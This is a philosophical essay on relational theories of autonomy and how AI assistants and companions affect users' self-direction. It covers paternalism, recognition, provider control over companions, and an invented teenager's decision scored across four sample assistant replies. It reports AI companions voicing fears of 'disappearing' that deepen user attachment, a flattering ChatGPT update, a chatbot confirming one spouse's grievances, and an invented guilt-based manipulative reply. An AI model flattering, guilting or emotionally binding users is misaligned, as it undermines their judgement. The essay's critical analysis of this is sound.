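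If good conditions are part of autonomy, it is hard to say what an autonomous woman would do in Lydia's position. The relevant conditions might be opportunities to succeed as her own society defines success. In that case she should take them and straighten her hair, so an ideal meant to help women resist oppression would lead her to go along with it. The conditions might instead be those of a society of equals. Then she should act as though she already lived in one, and she would get a worse review at work for it. Khader adds that one person who ignores a norm rarely changes it, because changing a norm usually takes many people acting together.

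Defenders can reply that their theory is about which opportunities people should have, not how Lydia should act. Khader accepts this of some versions, but thinks such a theory then can't serve as an ideal of character. That is true, though it may not trouble Oshana much, since a theory can cover what Lydia's society owes her without covering how she should behave. The argument is a stronger objection to advisers. An adviser who tells Lydia to stop caring what her colleagues think assumes she can do so without harming herself, and one who helps her become ever more agreeable assumes no other option is worth considering.

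### The danger of a licence to interfere

Khader also argues that these theories expose oppressed people to paternalism. The theories imply, by definition, that oppressed people are less autonomous than those who dominate them. Powerful people already tend to assume that others need decisions made for them, and these theories would give that assumption a feminist-sounding justification. They also weaken the usual argument against coercion, which is that coercion violates autonomy. If having options is part of autonomy, forcing new options on someone might even count as making her more autonomous.

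Khader also thinks the theories make some losses hard to see. Perhaps Lydia has come to enjoy doing her hair. A campaign that ended the custom would take away something she cares about, even if it gave women more choices in the long run. Anyone who regards opportunities and self-government as parts of a single good can tell her that the new opportunities make up for the loss. Khader wants people to take such losses into account, partly because they are often a clue to harms that outsiders can't see. The Pirzada women, for instance, depend on income from a shrine whose appeal depends on their visible purity. Khader doesn't claim, however, that such losses should stop social change.

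People do draw the conclusions that Khader fears. She quotes the editors of a 2018 collection on autonomy, who report that some readers of relational theories infer that we need not respect the choices of women who had few opportunities. Deveaux finds that proposals to restrict headscarves and face veils rely on a substantive ideal, which requires what a woman chooses to be compatible with personal autonomy. Opponents of the restrictions, including many of the women affected, also appeal to choice and freedom, so both sides can claim to be defending women's self-government.

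In reply to an earlier version of Khader's criticism, Stoljar said that women need the "freedom to do otherwise" than follow oppressive norms, but that nobody has to force them to use it. Khader answers that coercion is sometimes the best way to create an opportunity. Compulsory vaccination gives people the opportunity not to catch rubella, and the philosopher Clare Chambers has argued for banning breast implants so that women can escape the expectation to have large breasts. Stoljar also can't easily appeal to autonomy to justify letting women decline opportunities if autonomy consists partly in having them. Mackenzie, who divides autonomy into three dimensions, can say that a gain in one doesn't justify damage to another, but Khader thinks she still has to explain why a person's own judgement should take priority.

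Oshana's blunter defence is that social conditions, not concepts, take away people's power. Khader replies that concepts affect how people treat one another, and that when several definitions are reasonable, we may consider what each would be used for. This doesn't show that Oshana has described the Taliban Woman wrongly. But Khader also asks what the word "autonomy" adds to the description, and that question is hard to answer. We can already say, without giving anyone grounds to doubt the woman's judgement, that the law denies her power over her own life and her children's, and that this is a terrible harm.

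Stoljar agrees with Daventry that denying someone's autonomy doesn't imply disrespect for her. This is convincing on Oshana's theory, because to say "she has no control over her children's schooling" is to criticise the Taliban, not the woman's mind. It is less convincing on Babbitt's theory, which places the defect in the wife's sense of herself. On either theory, the reply addresses whether denying her autonomy is insulting, but not whether her lack of autonomy permits others to interfere. A surgeon might deeply respect Nora and still believe that her lack of autonomy entitled him to operate.

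The theories that Khader exempts are safer, but they still carry some risk. She acknowledges that on theories like Friedman's and Meyers's, oppressed people may be especially likely to lack autonomy, since nobody encouraged them to develop the skills it requires. This is only a tendency, and any particular woman may be an exception. An adviser who presumed that everyone from a certain background lacks autonomy would be making much the same mistake as Nora's surgeon.

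### When the paternalist causes the incapacity

Christman (2014), in *Relational Autonomy and the Social Dynamics of Paternalism*, considers cases, some involving especially vulnerable people, in which the paternalist's own attitudes and actions help determine whether the other person is autonomous. In such cases, whether she is competent and informed depends partly on how he treats her, so we can't establish this first and then work out how far he may interfere, as has been assumed so far in this debate.

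A son might worry that his elderly father is getting muddled about money. He begins to open his father's letters, answers for him at the bank, and sighs at his questions. A year later the father really can't manage his accounts, because he hasn't seen them in that time and has stopped believing he could follow them. The son will feel he has been proved right. If he had gone through the statements with his father once a month, he might never have needed to take over. In Benson's example, a physician does something similar to his wife by treating her temperament as an illness.

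The pattern also occurs in medicine. *Capturing and Promoting the Autonomy of Capacitous Vulnerable Adults* concerns patients who are vulnerable but legally able to decide for themselves. It argues that when courts and clinicians treat vulnerability as the opposite of autonomy, these patients receive paternalistic care that undermines the autonomy they have.

Christman's point doesn't rule out paternalism, since some people can't manage no matter how well others treat them. But it makes a paternalist's evidence suspect whenever he has helped produce it. He should find out what the person can do with support before concluding that she can't manage. An assistant that gave anxious users simpler answers and fewer choices could make the same mistake as the son, because it might help keep them anxious and then treat the anxiety in its transcripts as evidence for its policy.

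### Questioning a preference together

Khader doesn't think outsiders should leave every adaptive preference alone. In her 2011 book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, she argued that people can hold such preferences autonomously. She defines a preference as adaptive if it is bad for a person's basic flourishing, formed in conditions that were also bad for their flourishing, and would probably change in better conditions. This definition requires some view of what is good for people, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls her account a weak form of perfectionism, but it doesn't require anyone to decide that Vasanti lacks autonomy.

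An outsider who applies this definition can only form a suspicion. Khader wants him to work out with the people concerned whether the preference harms them, what it does for them, and which changes would help. In the 2020 article she argues that they usually know better than anyone what they would lose from a change, and are unlikely to support one that would leave them much worse off. She adds that adapting to bad conditions doesn't make someone a poor judge of the facts of her own situation. An aid worker who asked Vasanti why she stayed might learn that she had nowhere to sleep, in which case a room would help her more than a talk about self-worth. The anthropologist Lila Abu-Lughod likewise suggests working with Muslim women in their situations instead of seeking to "save" them.

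Deliberation can also fail. A woman who depends on an aid worker for a loan has good reason to tell him what he hopes to hear, and he still chooses which of her preferences to ask about. The process is worthwhile only if he is really prepared to drop his suspicion. But it has an advantage over Babbitt's approach because it gives the woman a way to correct him.

### Widening options without diagnosing ends

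An AI assistant faces a small version of the aid worker's problem whenever someone describes a plan that sounds like a sacrifice. Suppose a woman is giving up her job to look after her husband's parents, as wives in her family always have, and wants help with her resignation letter. The assistant could tell her that she has absorbed a sexist expectation and doesn't really want this. Or it could ask whether her employer allows unpaid leave and whether her husband's brothers could do some of the caregiving.

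Both replies might lead her to keep the job. But she can find out whether unpaid leave exists, and ignore it if she isn't interested, while she has no comparable way to check the claim that her wish isn't her own. If she denies that claim, her denial can be treated as another symptom, so nothing she says would count against the diagnosis.

Openly disagreeing with her is different, because an adviser who argues against a goal still treats it as hers. The assistant could say that five years out of work may leave her short of money in old age, and she could reply that she knows and that her mother-in-law raised her children.

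A diagnosis also needs much more evidence than the few paragraphs an assistant usually has. Someone who knew only that the Pirzada women veil and dislike the heat would not guess that their income depended on veiling, or that some of them used the veil to get to the cinema. The woman with the letter may be leaving a job she hates, or her husband may have promised that his parents' house will come to her. Her friends would probably know. If an assistant fills such gaps with what is typical of women in her position, it will sometimes be right, but neither it nor the woman will be able to tell when.

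The assistant also finds it harder to suggest options when it doesn't know her circumstances. Many options that exist in principle are not open to a particular person, or would have worse consequences for her than an outsider would expect. Before recommending that she refuse, the assistant should ask what would happen if she did. Narayan's idea of a bundle also applies here. The woman may want to care for her parents-in-law but keep her own income, and the assistant can help her find out whether she can do both.

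An assistant can steer people through the options it offers as well as the questions it asks. If it always suggested alternatives to caring for relatives but never suggested alternatives to a career, it would favour careers even if it never diagnosed anyone.

Some things users say do justify a firmer response. If the woman mentions that her husband holds her passport and collects her wages, the assistant shouldn't treat this as one more family custom. It can tell her that this may well be illegal and explain how she could get help without his knowing. Oshana's theory is useful to an adviser here, whatever one thinks of it as a definition of autonomy, because it directs attention to who has power over the woman's life. The assistant doesn't need an opinion on whether she really wants to look after his parents.

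## Whether an AI can be the other party in a relationship

Relational theorists had people in mind when they wrote about friends, spouses and critics. An AI assistant can ask the questions Keller's friend asks and raise the objections Westlund's critic raises, but it may still not be a friend or a critic in the sense that matters to autonomy. Whether it needs to be one depends on what the friend or critic contributes.

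A printed form can prompt reflection, supply an objection or point out an option, so these benefits don't require another party in a relationship. The widow might have kept back the same ten thousand pounds if the bank's transfer form had included a question about what she would live on if her roof needed replacing. A leaflet about unpaid leave could have helped the woman with the resignation letter as much as an assistant did. An assistant does all this much better than a form because it can fit its next question to the person's last answer. *Incorporating Machine-Others* (Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran, 2026) cites experiments in which conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and studies in which AI tutors helped underserved pupils, often through Socratic questioning.

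"We value your opinion" means little at the top of a questionnaire, because no one in particular is doing the valuing. Recognition, mutual vulnerability and the standing to demand reasons may also mean little when there is no one in particular on the other side.

### Recognition and authority over one's life

The philosophers Joel Anderson and Axel Honneth set out the best-known theory of recognition and autonomy in a 2005 essay. They argue that people can use the skills of autonomy only if they have certain attitudes toward themselves. Self-trust lets them take their own feelings and impulses seriously. Self-respect is the sense that they are entitled to make claims and decisions, and self-esteem is the sense that what they do with their lives is worthwhile.

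Hardly anyone can maintain these attitudes alone. On this theory, self-trust depends on love and friendship, self-respect on having the same rights as others, and self-esteem on living among people who can see the point of what one does. A father who gives up work to raise his children may struggle to see this as an achievement if everyone he meets treats him as unemployed. He may then find it harder to stand by his choice, even though nobody has interfered with it.

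Catriona Mackenzie argues that a woman has authority over her own life only if she sees herself as the person entitled to decide about it, and that she can keep seeing herself this way only if other people recognise that entitlement. Mackenzie discusses a patient, Mrs H, who has lost a leg to bone cancer and whose husband has left her because of her disability. Mrs H no longer wants to live. Her reasoning may be sound, but she has lost much of the regard that made her life seem worth making decisions about.

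Recognition could matter to autonomy because it produces attitudes that people need, or because being recognized is part of what having authority is. An AI is a much more plausible source of recognition on the first view than on the second.

### Whether simulated recognition is enough

Suppose Mrs H confides in an AI companion, which tells her every day that her life still matters. If recognition works only by producing the right attitudes, it shouldn't matter that the companion has no opinion of her, as long as she comes to respect herself again.

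Some people do seem to get this from a companion. Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Lovers*, interviewed 13 people who had AI companions, mostly on general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. They also analysed survey answers from 43 people and nearly 42,000 Reddit posts and comments. Six interviewees had histories of trauma, and eight described themselves as neurodivergent. Six of the 13 said the AI met emotional needs that the people around them didn't, and one called the relationship the most healing of their life. People whose companions had disappointed them were probably less likely to volunteer, so the study can't show how often this happens, but there is no reason to doubt that it does.

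Critics reply that such friendships lack reciprocity. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Can AI friends escape the charge of parasociality or inauthenticity?* cites Fröding and Peterson's term for them, "as-if friendships". Some defenders answer with a "relational turn", valuing a relationship more for how the parties interact than for what goes on inside them. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, suggest why what goes on inside them might still matter. Human attention is scarce, so a friend who spends an evening with Mrs H has chosen her over other people and activities, whereas an AI companion that could hold a million such conversations at once gives up nothing to talk to her.

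Recognition is also more convincing from someone who might have withheld it. The people Lee and colleagues studied seem to have felt this. Some described the first time their companion "called out" something they had done as a milestone, and companions that disagreed with them seemed more authentic. Such disagreement can make a companion more useful, but a company could also add a little of it to make users more attached, and users couldn't tell which purpose it served.

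If recognition is part of having authority, simulated recognition is not enough. A patient has authority over her treatment partly because the hospital acts on her decision. An AI companion that tells her "it's your choice" cannot stop an operation she has refused. Machines can still convey recognition from an institution. When a computer prints the letter telling a tenant she has won her case, the letter counts as recognition of her rights because it carries a court's authority. An insurer's chatbot can also block recognition, as hospital staff do when they treat a patient's refusal as confusion.

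The stay-at-home father's case is somewhere in between. An assistant's own admiration may be worth little to him, but the assistant can truthfully tell him that many people value what he does and help him find some who live nearby.

### Vulnerability on one side

In a friendship, each person can hurt the other, which gives both a reason to take care. Earp and colleagues assume that current AI systems have no feelings, and conclude that relationships with them lack mutual vulnerability. If they are right, a user who tells an AI companion her secrets learns nothing in return that could be used to hurt it.

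The appearance of vulnerability can still affect people strongly. Some of the AI companions in Lee and colleagues' interviews expressed fears of "disappearing", which often intensified the bond. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) quotes a user of the companion app Replika who realised that the chatbot's existence seemed to depend on their conversations. Although the user knew it was a program, they felt responsible for it and stopped talking to it for about a day, troubled by what would happen to it if they could no longer be there.

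This makes it harder to assess the most striking change of belief in the interviews. One participant left a religion and credited the companion's influence. A companion could help with such a decision in ways any relational theorist would welcome, for instance by being the first listener outside the congregation. But this participant's companion was one of those that had voiced a fear of disappearing. People find it hard to think freely about their faith with a spouse who is afraid of losing them, and the spouse's fear is at least real. The change of belief alone is not evidence for or against the companion, but it does show that an AI can be involved in a decision as large as any that Meyers or Friedman had in mind.

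### Leuenberger on companions and identity

In *Who Am I When You're a Bot?* (*Journal of Applied Philosophy*, 2026), the philosopher Muriel Leuenberger analyzes how AI companions might affect the way people see themselves. People learn who they are partly from others' reactions, as when someone decides she is funny because her friends laugh. In *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be*, a summary of the article, Leuenberger asks what happens when the reactions come from an AI.

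She sees opportunities in conversations with an AI. They are entirely about the user, so they can encourage reflection much as a diary does and help the user notice inconsistencies or self-deception. It is easier to tell an AI than a person about something embarrassing, shocking or repetitive. Agreeable replies can build a more confident self-image. Users can also try out identities safely. A man who has never told anyone that he wants to leave the army could say it to an AI companion first and find out how it sounds.

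Many of the risks come from the same features. Companions tend not to react to cruelty with the anger or resistance it deserves, so an abusive user may not recognise the harm in what he does. A companion also has only the user's own account of himself. It can't watch him at a party or ask his sister about him, so it is a poor judge of whether he is deceiving himself. Companions also require no empathy from their users, and Leuenberger worries that people who get used to this may find human closeness harder.

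A diary or an empty room could offer most of the opportunities Leuenberger describes, though to a lesser degree. Several of the risks she describes arise because nobody is there to be hurt, to see for themselves or to object. This fits the contrast with the printed form quite well, though an AI companion blurs it by reacting as if somebody were there. Leuenberger suggests letting users adjust how agreeable their companion is. This would probably help, but a user who can reduce disagreement whenever it stings can learn less from it than someone whose brother keeps arguing with them.

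She also points out that people with AI companions often face shame and stigma. One person in Lee and colleagues' study let their adult children believe the AI was for business. On Anderson and Honneth's theory, this matters because a relationship that supports a person's self-trust in private may also reduce the social regard that their self-esteem depends on.

### An assistant with no position of its own

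Most people don't have an AI companion in this sense, but many have an assistant that answers their emails and plans their days. In *The Intercepted Self*, Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025) ask what this will do to a relational self, one whose preferences form in its dealings with people and things. They say that AI "intercepts" people's initiatives when it anticipates what they would do, which can happen in the things people produce, the situations they act in and how they relate to themselves. They imagine an assistant that picks a woman's dish at a new restaurant and her outfit for a date with someone a similar system chose.

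A human secretary acts on her employer's behalf, but she has a life and a point of view of her own. Schiller and colleagues observe that an AI assistant has neither, and that designers want its actions to stay within what the user expects. Such an assistant seems to fit the ideal of an AI that does not steer, since it adds no goals to the user's. But if it always books the kind of place the user has liked before, the user has fewer occasions to discover that their tastes have changed. A human secretary might have prompted that discovery by saying she was tired of the place.

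The argument is speculative, as Schiller and colleagues acknowledge. It seems weakest for routine tasks, since nobody becomes more autonomous by copying an address from an email into a map. It is stronger when people form their preferences by making the choice, as Sharon did when she tried out different courses.

### A chatbot's verdict in a marriage

Cuffari and colleagues start from enactive theory, which treats thinking as something living bodies do as they deal with their surroundings and one another. In a real conversation, two people with their own needs and standards produce something that neither controls, and the friction between them is part of how each one changes. A language model, they argue, has no standards or stake of its own, so the human alone gives the exchange meaning. They call this susceptive sense-making.

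Their example is a kind of marital dispute that journalists reported in 2025. An unhappy spouse asks ChatGPT for advice, it confirms every suspicion, and the spouse raises the matter at home. This catches the other spouse off guard, because the judgment was already complete before the argument began. Cuffari and colleagues think that the couple can then no longer work out what is happening between them, because one of them isn't open to what the other could contribute. They compare the effect to receiving a letter from someone's lawyers. The judgment carries more weight than one person's complaint, and the spouse who never consulted the chatbot has to deal with it too.

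They admit that they can't interpret such cases with certainty, and a few press stories are weak evidence about marriage. People also brought other people's judgments into arguments with their spouses long before chatbots. A wife might tell her husband, "My sister thinks you're controlling." But he can ring the sister and give his side. She may have seen the couple together, and she knows that she will have to face him at family gatherings if she was unfair. She may still be wrong, but she has reasons to be careful.

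An AI doesn't always come between partners. Several of the people Lee and colleagues interviewed had human partners, and some said that talking to their AI companion first left them calmer and kinder at home. The effect may depend on whether a person leaves the conversation with a verdict or with a question for their partner. If the assistant had suggested a question for the wife to ask her husband, he could still have helped answer it.

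### What the provider controls

No company can replace the sister overnight with a more agreeable one, even if she is biased. Earp and colleagues call relationships with AI "layered" because the provider indirectly takes part in them throughout. They compare this to parents hiring a nanny, whose contract limits her relationship with the child. But parents care what happens to the child when the nanny leaves, whereas a provider has no such intrinsic interest in its users and may find it more profitable to use its computers for something else.

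Manzini and colleagues had already stressed the provider's role in 2024, in an early framework for judging whether a person's relationship with an AI assistant is appropriate. They based it on benefit, flourishing, autonomy and care, which are values people look for in relationships with one another. One of their concerns was people who come to depend on an assistant whose developer has made no adequate commitment to their needs. Earp and colleagues also take from them the point that a romantic chatbot gathers intimate details of the user's emotional life, while the user can find out little about how it works or what happens to her data.

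The philosopher Benjamin Lange thinks that provider control is the central problem. Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, argues that the norms of personal relationships presuppose three conditions:

- what each party contributes comes from that party, and not from an outsider's specifications;
- no outsider can decide at will how either party behaves towards the other;
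- no outsider can replace one of the parties while the relationship formally continues.

The first condition requires that a friend's character, however she came by it, is now her own and can resist pressure. It doesn't require her to be free of upbringing or culture, which would conflict with every relational theory. The nanny meets all three conditions, because parents who dislike her temperament have to hire someone else. An AI companion fails all three. In February 2023 Luka, the company behind Replika, removed sexual role-play from the app, and users returned to companions that seemed cold and unfamiliar. In April 2025 OpenAI made ChatGPT markedly more flattering for all users, then reversed the change within days.

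Lange illustrates the result with *Cyrano de Bergerac*, the play in which Cyrano hides under a balcony and feeds Christian the words that win Roxane. Roxane can't hold Christian answerable for words that weren't his. Lange thinks telling her the truth wouldn't fix this, because she would still be addressing Christian. Similarly, a user whose AI companion has changed can complain to the companion, but the companion didn't make the change.

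Lange concludes from this that it is wrong, unless other reasons outweigh the wrong, to design a product that invites people to expect commitment its structure can't support. The argument doesn't depend on whether AI systems have minds. Nor does it depend on any update being harmful, since the expectation and the power to disappoint it are there from the start. Lange applies a weaker form of the argument to general assistants whose providers know that people confide in these assistants but do nothing about it.

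The interviews support much of this. Survey respondents rated the AI company's influence on their relationship higher than that of their online communities and friends, and not significantly lower than the companion's own. After OpenAI replaced the model GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, people described companions as "censored" or "lobotomized". But users had more control than Lange's account might suggest. Many copied their companion's instructions and memories to another company's system, and at least one had moved to a model on a private computer, which Lange agrees would avoid the problem. Some also preferred the new version, including one person who was glad that the companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic".

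### Whether an assistant can answer for itself

Christman's questioning machine left open whether a person could owe a machine an answer, and whether a machine could answer for what it had told that person. An AI assistant can give reasons for its advice and change the advice when the user objects. In a single conversation, this may look just like the answerability Westlund describes.

Over the long term, an AI assistant is much less like the other party in a relationship. Suppose a friend advises a woman to leave her husband, and the advice turns out badly. The friend may have to explain herself, help with the children and live with having been wrong. An assistant can apologize at once, and might do so even if the advice had been good. It may have no record of the conversation, or its provider may have since replaced the model. Earp and colleagues note that many people think AI systems can't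 take moral responsibility at all, and that this counts against giving them authority over anyone.

An assistant has little standing to demand reasons from the widow, because nothing of its own depends on what she does with her savings. If she asks it to question her, it helps her prepare an explanation that she owes to herself or to the people her decision affects. This can be useful practice, like answering an imaginary critic, but it is a poor substitute if she never has to explain herself to anyone who could be hurt by the answer. Cuffari and colleagues suspect that people who get used to smooth exchanges with chatbots may lose some of their ability to handle real differences, though they say this still needs study.

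### Restraint or accountability

All this seems to restore the case for non-steering. Relational theorists defend the influence of friends and family, who care about the person and have to deal with her afterwards. If an assistant is neither friend nor family, this defence doesn't cover its influence. That influence is the provider's, spread over all its users, and the provider may have commercial aims. Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel Companionship*, argue that companion apps exploit loneliness and turn intimacy into a commodity. Knox and colleagues propose, as a hypothesis to test, that commercial incentives and designs that serve a user's immediate wishes can reduce her autonomy. They compare such designs to handing a cigarette to someone who wants one now but also wants to quit smoking.

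The argument succeeds against an assistant pursuing its provider's agenda, since users can't see that agenda or argue with it as they can with a friend's. But provider control gives the assistant much less reason to avoid questions that the user has asked for and can answer either way. The assistant didn't have to be the widow's friend to ask about her roof, or for her to benefit from the question.

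A rule against steering also leaves the provider with most of its power. The provider writes the rule, trains the assistant to follow it and can reword it, as OpenAI has done several times. Luka's update distressed its users even though it favoured no view about how they should live. Users may even experience restraint as further control by the provider. When ChatGPT began to deflect intimate conversations, people in Lee and colleagues' study said the company was refusing to let their companion speak, and many found ways round the restrictions.

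Others therefore want to make providers accountable. Lange proposes independent review of updates that affect established relationships, notice before a companion's manner changes, limits on making money from intimate disclosures, and help for users when a service closes. Providers should also not design a companion to promise "I'll always be here for you" unless they are willing to keep that promise. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) compares seven governance frameworks, finds that all treat every encounter with AI as the use of a tool, and recommends "relational impact assessments". Cuffari and colleagues want democratic participation in how companies design these systems.

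Lange concedes that such measures only partly replace being able to confront the person responsible. A notice period may be little comfort to someone grieving over a companion. This limitation may matter less to someone who wants advice. She needs somebody to answer for the influence on her, but it needn't be the AI itself. When OpenAI admitted that its April 2025 update was too sycophantic and withdrew it, the company was answering to its users as customers, but withdrawing the update still stopped the flattery.

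Accountability also has a weakness, because reviewers need a standard to hold the provider to. Suppose a woman asks her AI companion whether she should spend more evenings with her sister, and the provider earns more when she stays in. A reviewer who had only Lange's procedures could check whether the provider had announced its last update. With a rule against serving the provider's interests, the reviewer could compare thousands of such conversations and see whether the companion kept finding reasons for users to stay at home.

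## Judging one conversation by relational standards

A reviewer who established that an AI companion never favoured its provider's interests would still have to judge particular replies to know whether it had advised anyone well. The relational theories suggest five tests for this, and an example conversation shows how the tests work together. Hannah, her family, the assistant's replies and the later scores are all invented.

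Hannah is eighteen and has a place to study chemistry at a university three hours from home. Her mother has multiple sclerosis, which has got worse since the spring. Hannah tells an assistant that she is probably going to turn the place down. Her father works nights, her brother has just moved in with his girlfriend, and everyone in the family assumes she will stay and look after her mother. She adds that it's fine, because she was never that sure about chemistry anyway.

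The assistant might reply in any of four ways:

- Balanced: "That's a big decision. A degree would bring independence, new friends and better job prospects. Staying would let you support your mum and be near your family. You may want to think about money, how her illness is likely to progress and whether you could reapply later. Only you can decide what matters most."
- Approving: "What a loving thing to do. You obviously know what really matters, and your mum is lucky to have you. Trust your instincts. Shall I help you write to the university?"
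- Frank: "I think it's too soon to give up the place. You've told me what your dad and brother are doing, but not what you want, or whether your mum has asked you to stay. Some universities will hold a place for a year. I've only heard a little about this, so I may be missing something. What makes staying seem right to you?"
- Guilt-based: "Imagine your mum watching you throw away your future because of her. She'll blame herself every single day. Is that really what you want to do to her? If you love her, you'll take the place."

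A strict rule against steering would favour the balanced reply. The frank and guilt-based replies express the same opinion, so they can differ only in how the assistant tries to persuade her.

### Applying the five tests

Meyers's test is whether the reply gives Hannah practice in working out what she wants. Christman's is whether she would accept the influence if she saw how it worked. McLeod's is whether she ends up trusting her own judgement about as much as she should, and Westlund's is whether the assistant treats her as someone who can give reasons. Oshana's is whether Hannah has real power over what happens to her.

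| Test | Balanced | Approving | Frank | Guilt-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills of self-direction (Meyers) | Slight help: names things to weigh | Fails: nothing to think about | Passes: draws attention to her own wishes | Fails: one feeling crowds out the rest |
| Acceptance on reflection (Christman) | Passes | Unclear | Probably passes | Fails |
| Justified self-trust (McLeod) | Little effect | Fails: confidence without grounds | Passes, with some risk | Fails: makes her doubt her own motives |
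| Answerability (Westlund) | Weak: no request for reasons | Fails | Passes | Fails: the question allows only one answer |
| Real options (Oshana) | Slight help: mentions reapplying | Fails: helps her close an option | Passes: mentions a deferral she can check | Passes, if it works |

The five tests mostly give similar results. The frank reply does best, and the guilt-based reply fails four of them, although both replies express the same opinion. Even if Hannah came to love chemistry, she would probably be angry to realise how the assistant had led her to it.

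The guilt-based reply has merit only on the test of real options. If it works, Hannah will probably end up with a degree, an income and a life that her family doesn't run, which is much of what Oshana thinks an autonomous person needs. It may even do better on this test than the balanced reply, because Hannah could turn the place down after reading the balanced one. An adviser who used only this test could therefore justify manipulating her for the sake of her future autonomy.

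Hannah would probably accept the approving reply on reflection, since it was kind and supported what she already planned to do. But she might feel differently if she learned that the assistant would have praised her just as warmly for going.

The frank reply also carries risks. If her family calls her selfish whenever she mentions university, she may hear it as one more person telling her she is wrong. Or she may simply obey the assistant instead of her family. The balanced reply avoids both risks, which is a real advantage when the assistant knows so little about her. But it doesn't address the oddest feature of her message, that she hardly mentions herself. The frank reply gives her a chance to say whether she really was never sure of chemistry or is talking herself out of something she thinks she can't have.

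The comparison is a little unfair to the balanced reply, however. An assistant could mention deferral and ask why staying seems right without giving an opinion, and that reply would do nearly as well as the frank one on all five tests. Most of the frank reply's benefit comes from its question and the information about deferral. Its opinion adds a smaller benefit by telling Hannah which way the assistant leans, so she can allow for it, and by showing her that someone could think the place worth keeping, which she may not have heard at home.

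None of this requires her to go. She might answer that she has dreaded the course since she applied, and that a year with her mother is the one thing she is sure about. The assistant should then help her write to the university.

### The same replies every day for a year

Suppose Hannah talks to the assistant every evening for a year about her mother, her brother, money and whether she can go out on Saturday, and it always answers in the same way.

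The verdict on frankness changes most. After a few months Hannah may stop looking for what she has left out, because the assistant will point it out anyway. If it finds a gap in her thinking every time, she may also conclude that her thinking always has gaps. So a kind of reply that passed the tests of skills and self-trust on the first evening could fail both if it became a habit. The assistant could reduce this risk by asking what she thinks she has missed before giving its view, and by telling her when she has missed nothing.

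Approval does more damage over a year, and Hannah is unlikely to notice. On the first evening she could still compare the praise with her own doubts. By the end of the year she may feel sure of every decision but unable to make one without checking with the assistant. She would then readily accept its influence, but she would be judging that influence by standards it had helped to form.

If the assistant stays balanced, Hannah might learn to list considerations by herself, which would be a real gain in skill. But she could also go over the same list all summer until the university gave her place to someone else, which would leave her with one option fewer even though nobody had steered her. The assistant also never asks for her reasons, and this matters more if no friend or relative asks for them either.

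The one argument for using guilt fails. Even if guilt gets Hannah to university, a year of it will have taught her to do whatever makes her feel less guilty. Her family, who are probably better at making her feel guilty than the assistant is, can then use guilt to bring her home.

### Mackenzie's three dimensions

Five verdicts are hard to use when they conflict. The philosopher Catriona Mackenzie offers a way to organise them in her chapter of Veltman and Piper's collection. She thinks philosophers have made a mistake in looking for a single set of necessary and sufficient conditions for autonomy and then attacking one another's lists with counterexamples. On her view the concept has three dimensions, which affect one another but can come apart:

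- Self-determination is having the freedom and opportunities to make and carry out choices that matter to one's life.
- Self-governance is having the skills to make choices that express one's identity and values, where those values are one's own.
- Self-authorisation is regarding oneself as entitled to run one's own life and to decide what counts as a reason in it.

Oshana's test belongs under self-determination, Meyers's and Christman's under self-governance, and McLeod's and Westlund's under self-authorisation. In a later handbook chapter, *Relational autonomy*, Mackenzie proposes that the distinction could resolve debates between relational theories. A woman under severe oppression may govern herself with great skill and still lack self-determination. A man with money, education and every legal freedom may lack self-authorisation because he has never thought himself entitled to disagree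 with his father. If autonomy is one thing, theorists have to deny either that she has it or that he lacks it.

Mackenzie treats each dimension as a matter of degree, and thinks people can assess it for a single decision, for one area of life or for a life as a whole. Hannah might decide about chemistry perfectly well and still have little say in anything else at home. The standard can also vary with the purpose. Mackenzie suggests that it may make sense for democratic citizenship to require extensive opportunities for everyone but only modest skill in self-government. She thinks self-governance and self-authorisation may matter more in medical decisions.

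She also answers the worry that demanding theories invite paternalism. If other people's treatment of someone has damaged her ability to govern herself, that is a reason to change how they treat her and to give her support, but it doesn't entitle anyone to decide for her. Evidence that Hannah doesn't trust her own judgement would therefore be a reason for an assistant to help her think for herself.

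The three dimensions clarify the conflict over the guilt-based reply but don't resolve it. The reply may preserve an opportunity, which supports self-determination, but it also harms self-determination, because Mackenzie counts freedom from manipulation among the liberties it requires. She generally gives opportunities priority, because she thinks the freedoms that matter are those that promote real opportunities. An adviser who borrowed only that idea might accept a little manipulation for the sake of a university place. The stronger objection concerns self-governance, because the reply works by keeping Hannah from using the skills she needs to govern herself.

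The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether any of the three dimensions is necessary or sufficient for autonomy. In *Autonomia osobowa z perspektywy relacyjnej teorii autonomii Catriony Mackenzie*, Mateusz Penczek (2024) reads Mackenzie as holding that none of the seven conditions she lists under these dimensions is strictly necessary. A person who falls short on one condition can partly make up for it on another, though a shortfall in self-governance seems the hardest to offset. Poor opportunities or lack of recognition should never be the only ground for denying that someone is autonomous.

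This flexibility protects the theory from counterexamples but also makes it easier to abuse. The same woman could count as autonomous for one purpose and not for another, so whoever chose the purpose would largely determine the verdict. An assistant's provider could defend the approving reply by giving more weight to Hannah's sense of entitlement to decide, and the guilt-based reply by giving more weight to her opportunities. The weights restrain an adviser only if someone sets them before seeing the reply.

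Penczek also objects that Mackenzie's conditions describe a person and aren't enough to judge a single decision. Hannah might have ample skills, confidence and opportunities and still turn the place down at two in the morning after a row with her brother, against what she cares about. Penczek would therefore add a condition that the decision must fit the person's identity. This seems right, and it strengthens the case for asking Hannah why she wants to stay, because the assistant has no other way to find out whether the decision fits.

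### A formula for autonomy-preserving replies

Two computer scientists at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, have tried to put numbers on a standard of this kind. Manir and Oates (2026), in *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents*, aim at what they call "support without dependency". Four small language models score each possible reply from 1 to 5 for autonomy support, risk of dependency, risk of coercion, and supportiveness. A formula then combines the scores into a single utility:

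U = (1.00 × autonomy) − (1.00 × dependency) − (1.25 × coercion) + (0.35 × supportiveness)

For each message, a small chatbot writes five candidate replies and sends the one with the highest utility. A "care signal", an estimate between 0 and 1 of how vulnerable the user is, controls the wording of one candidate. A higher estimate makes that wording more cautious and predictable.

The researchers also built a benchmark of 2,000 artificial conversations in six categories. Four are ways for support to go wrong:

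- reassurance dependence, in which a user keeps returning to hear that everything is all right;
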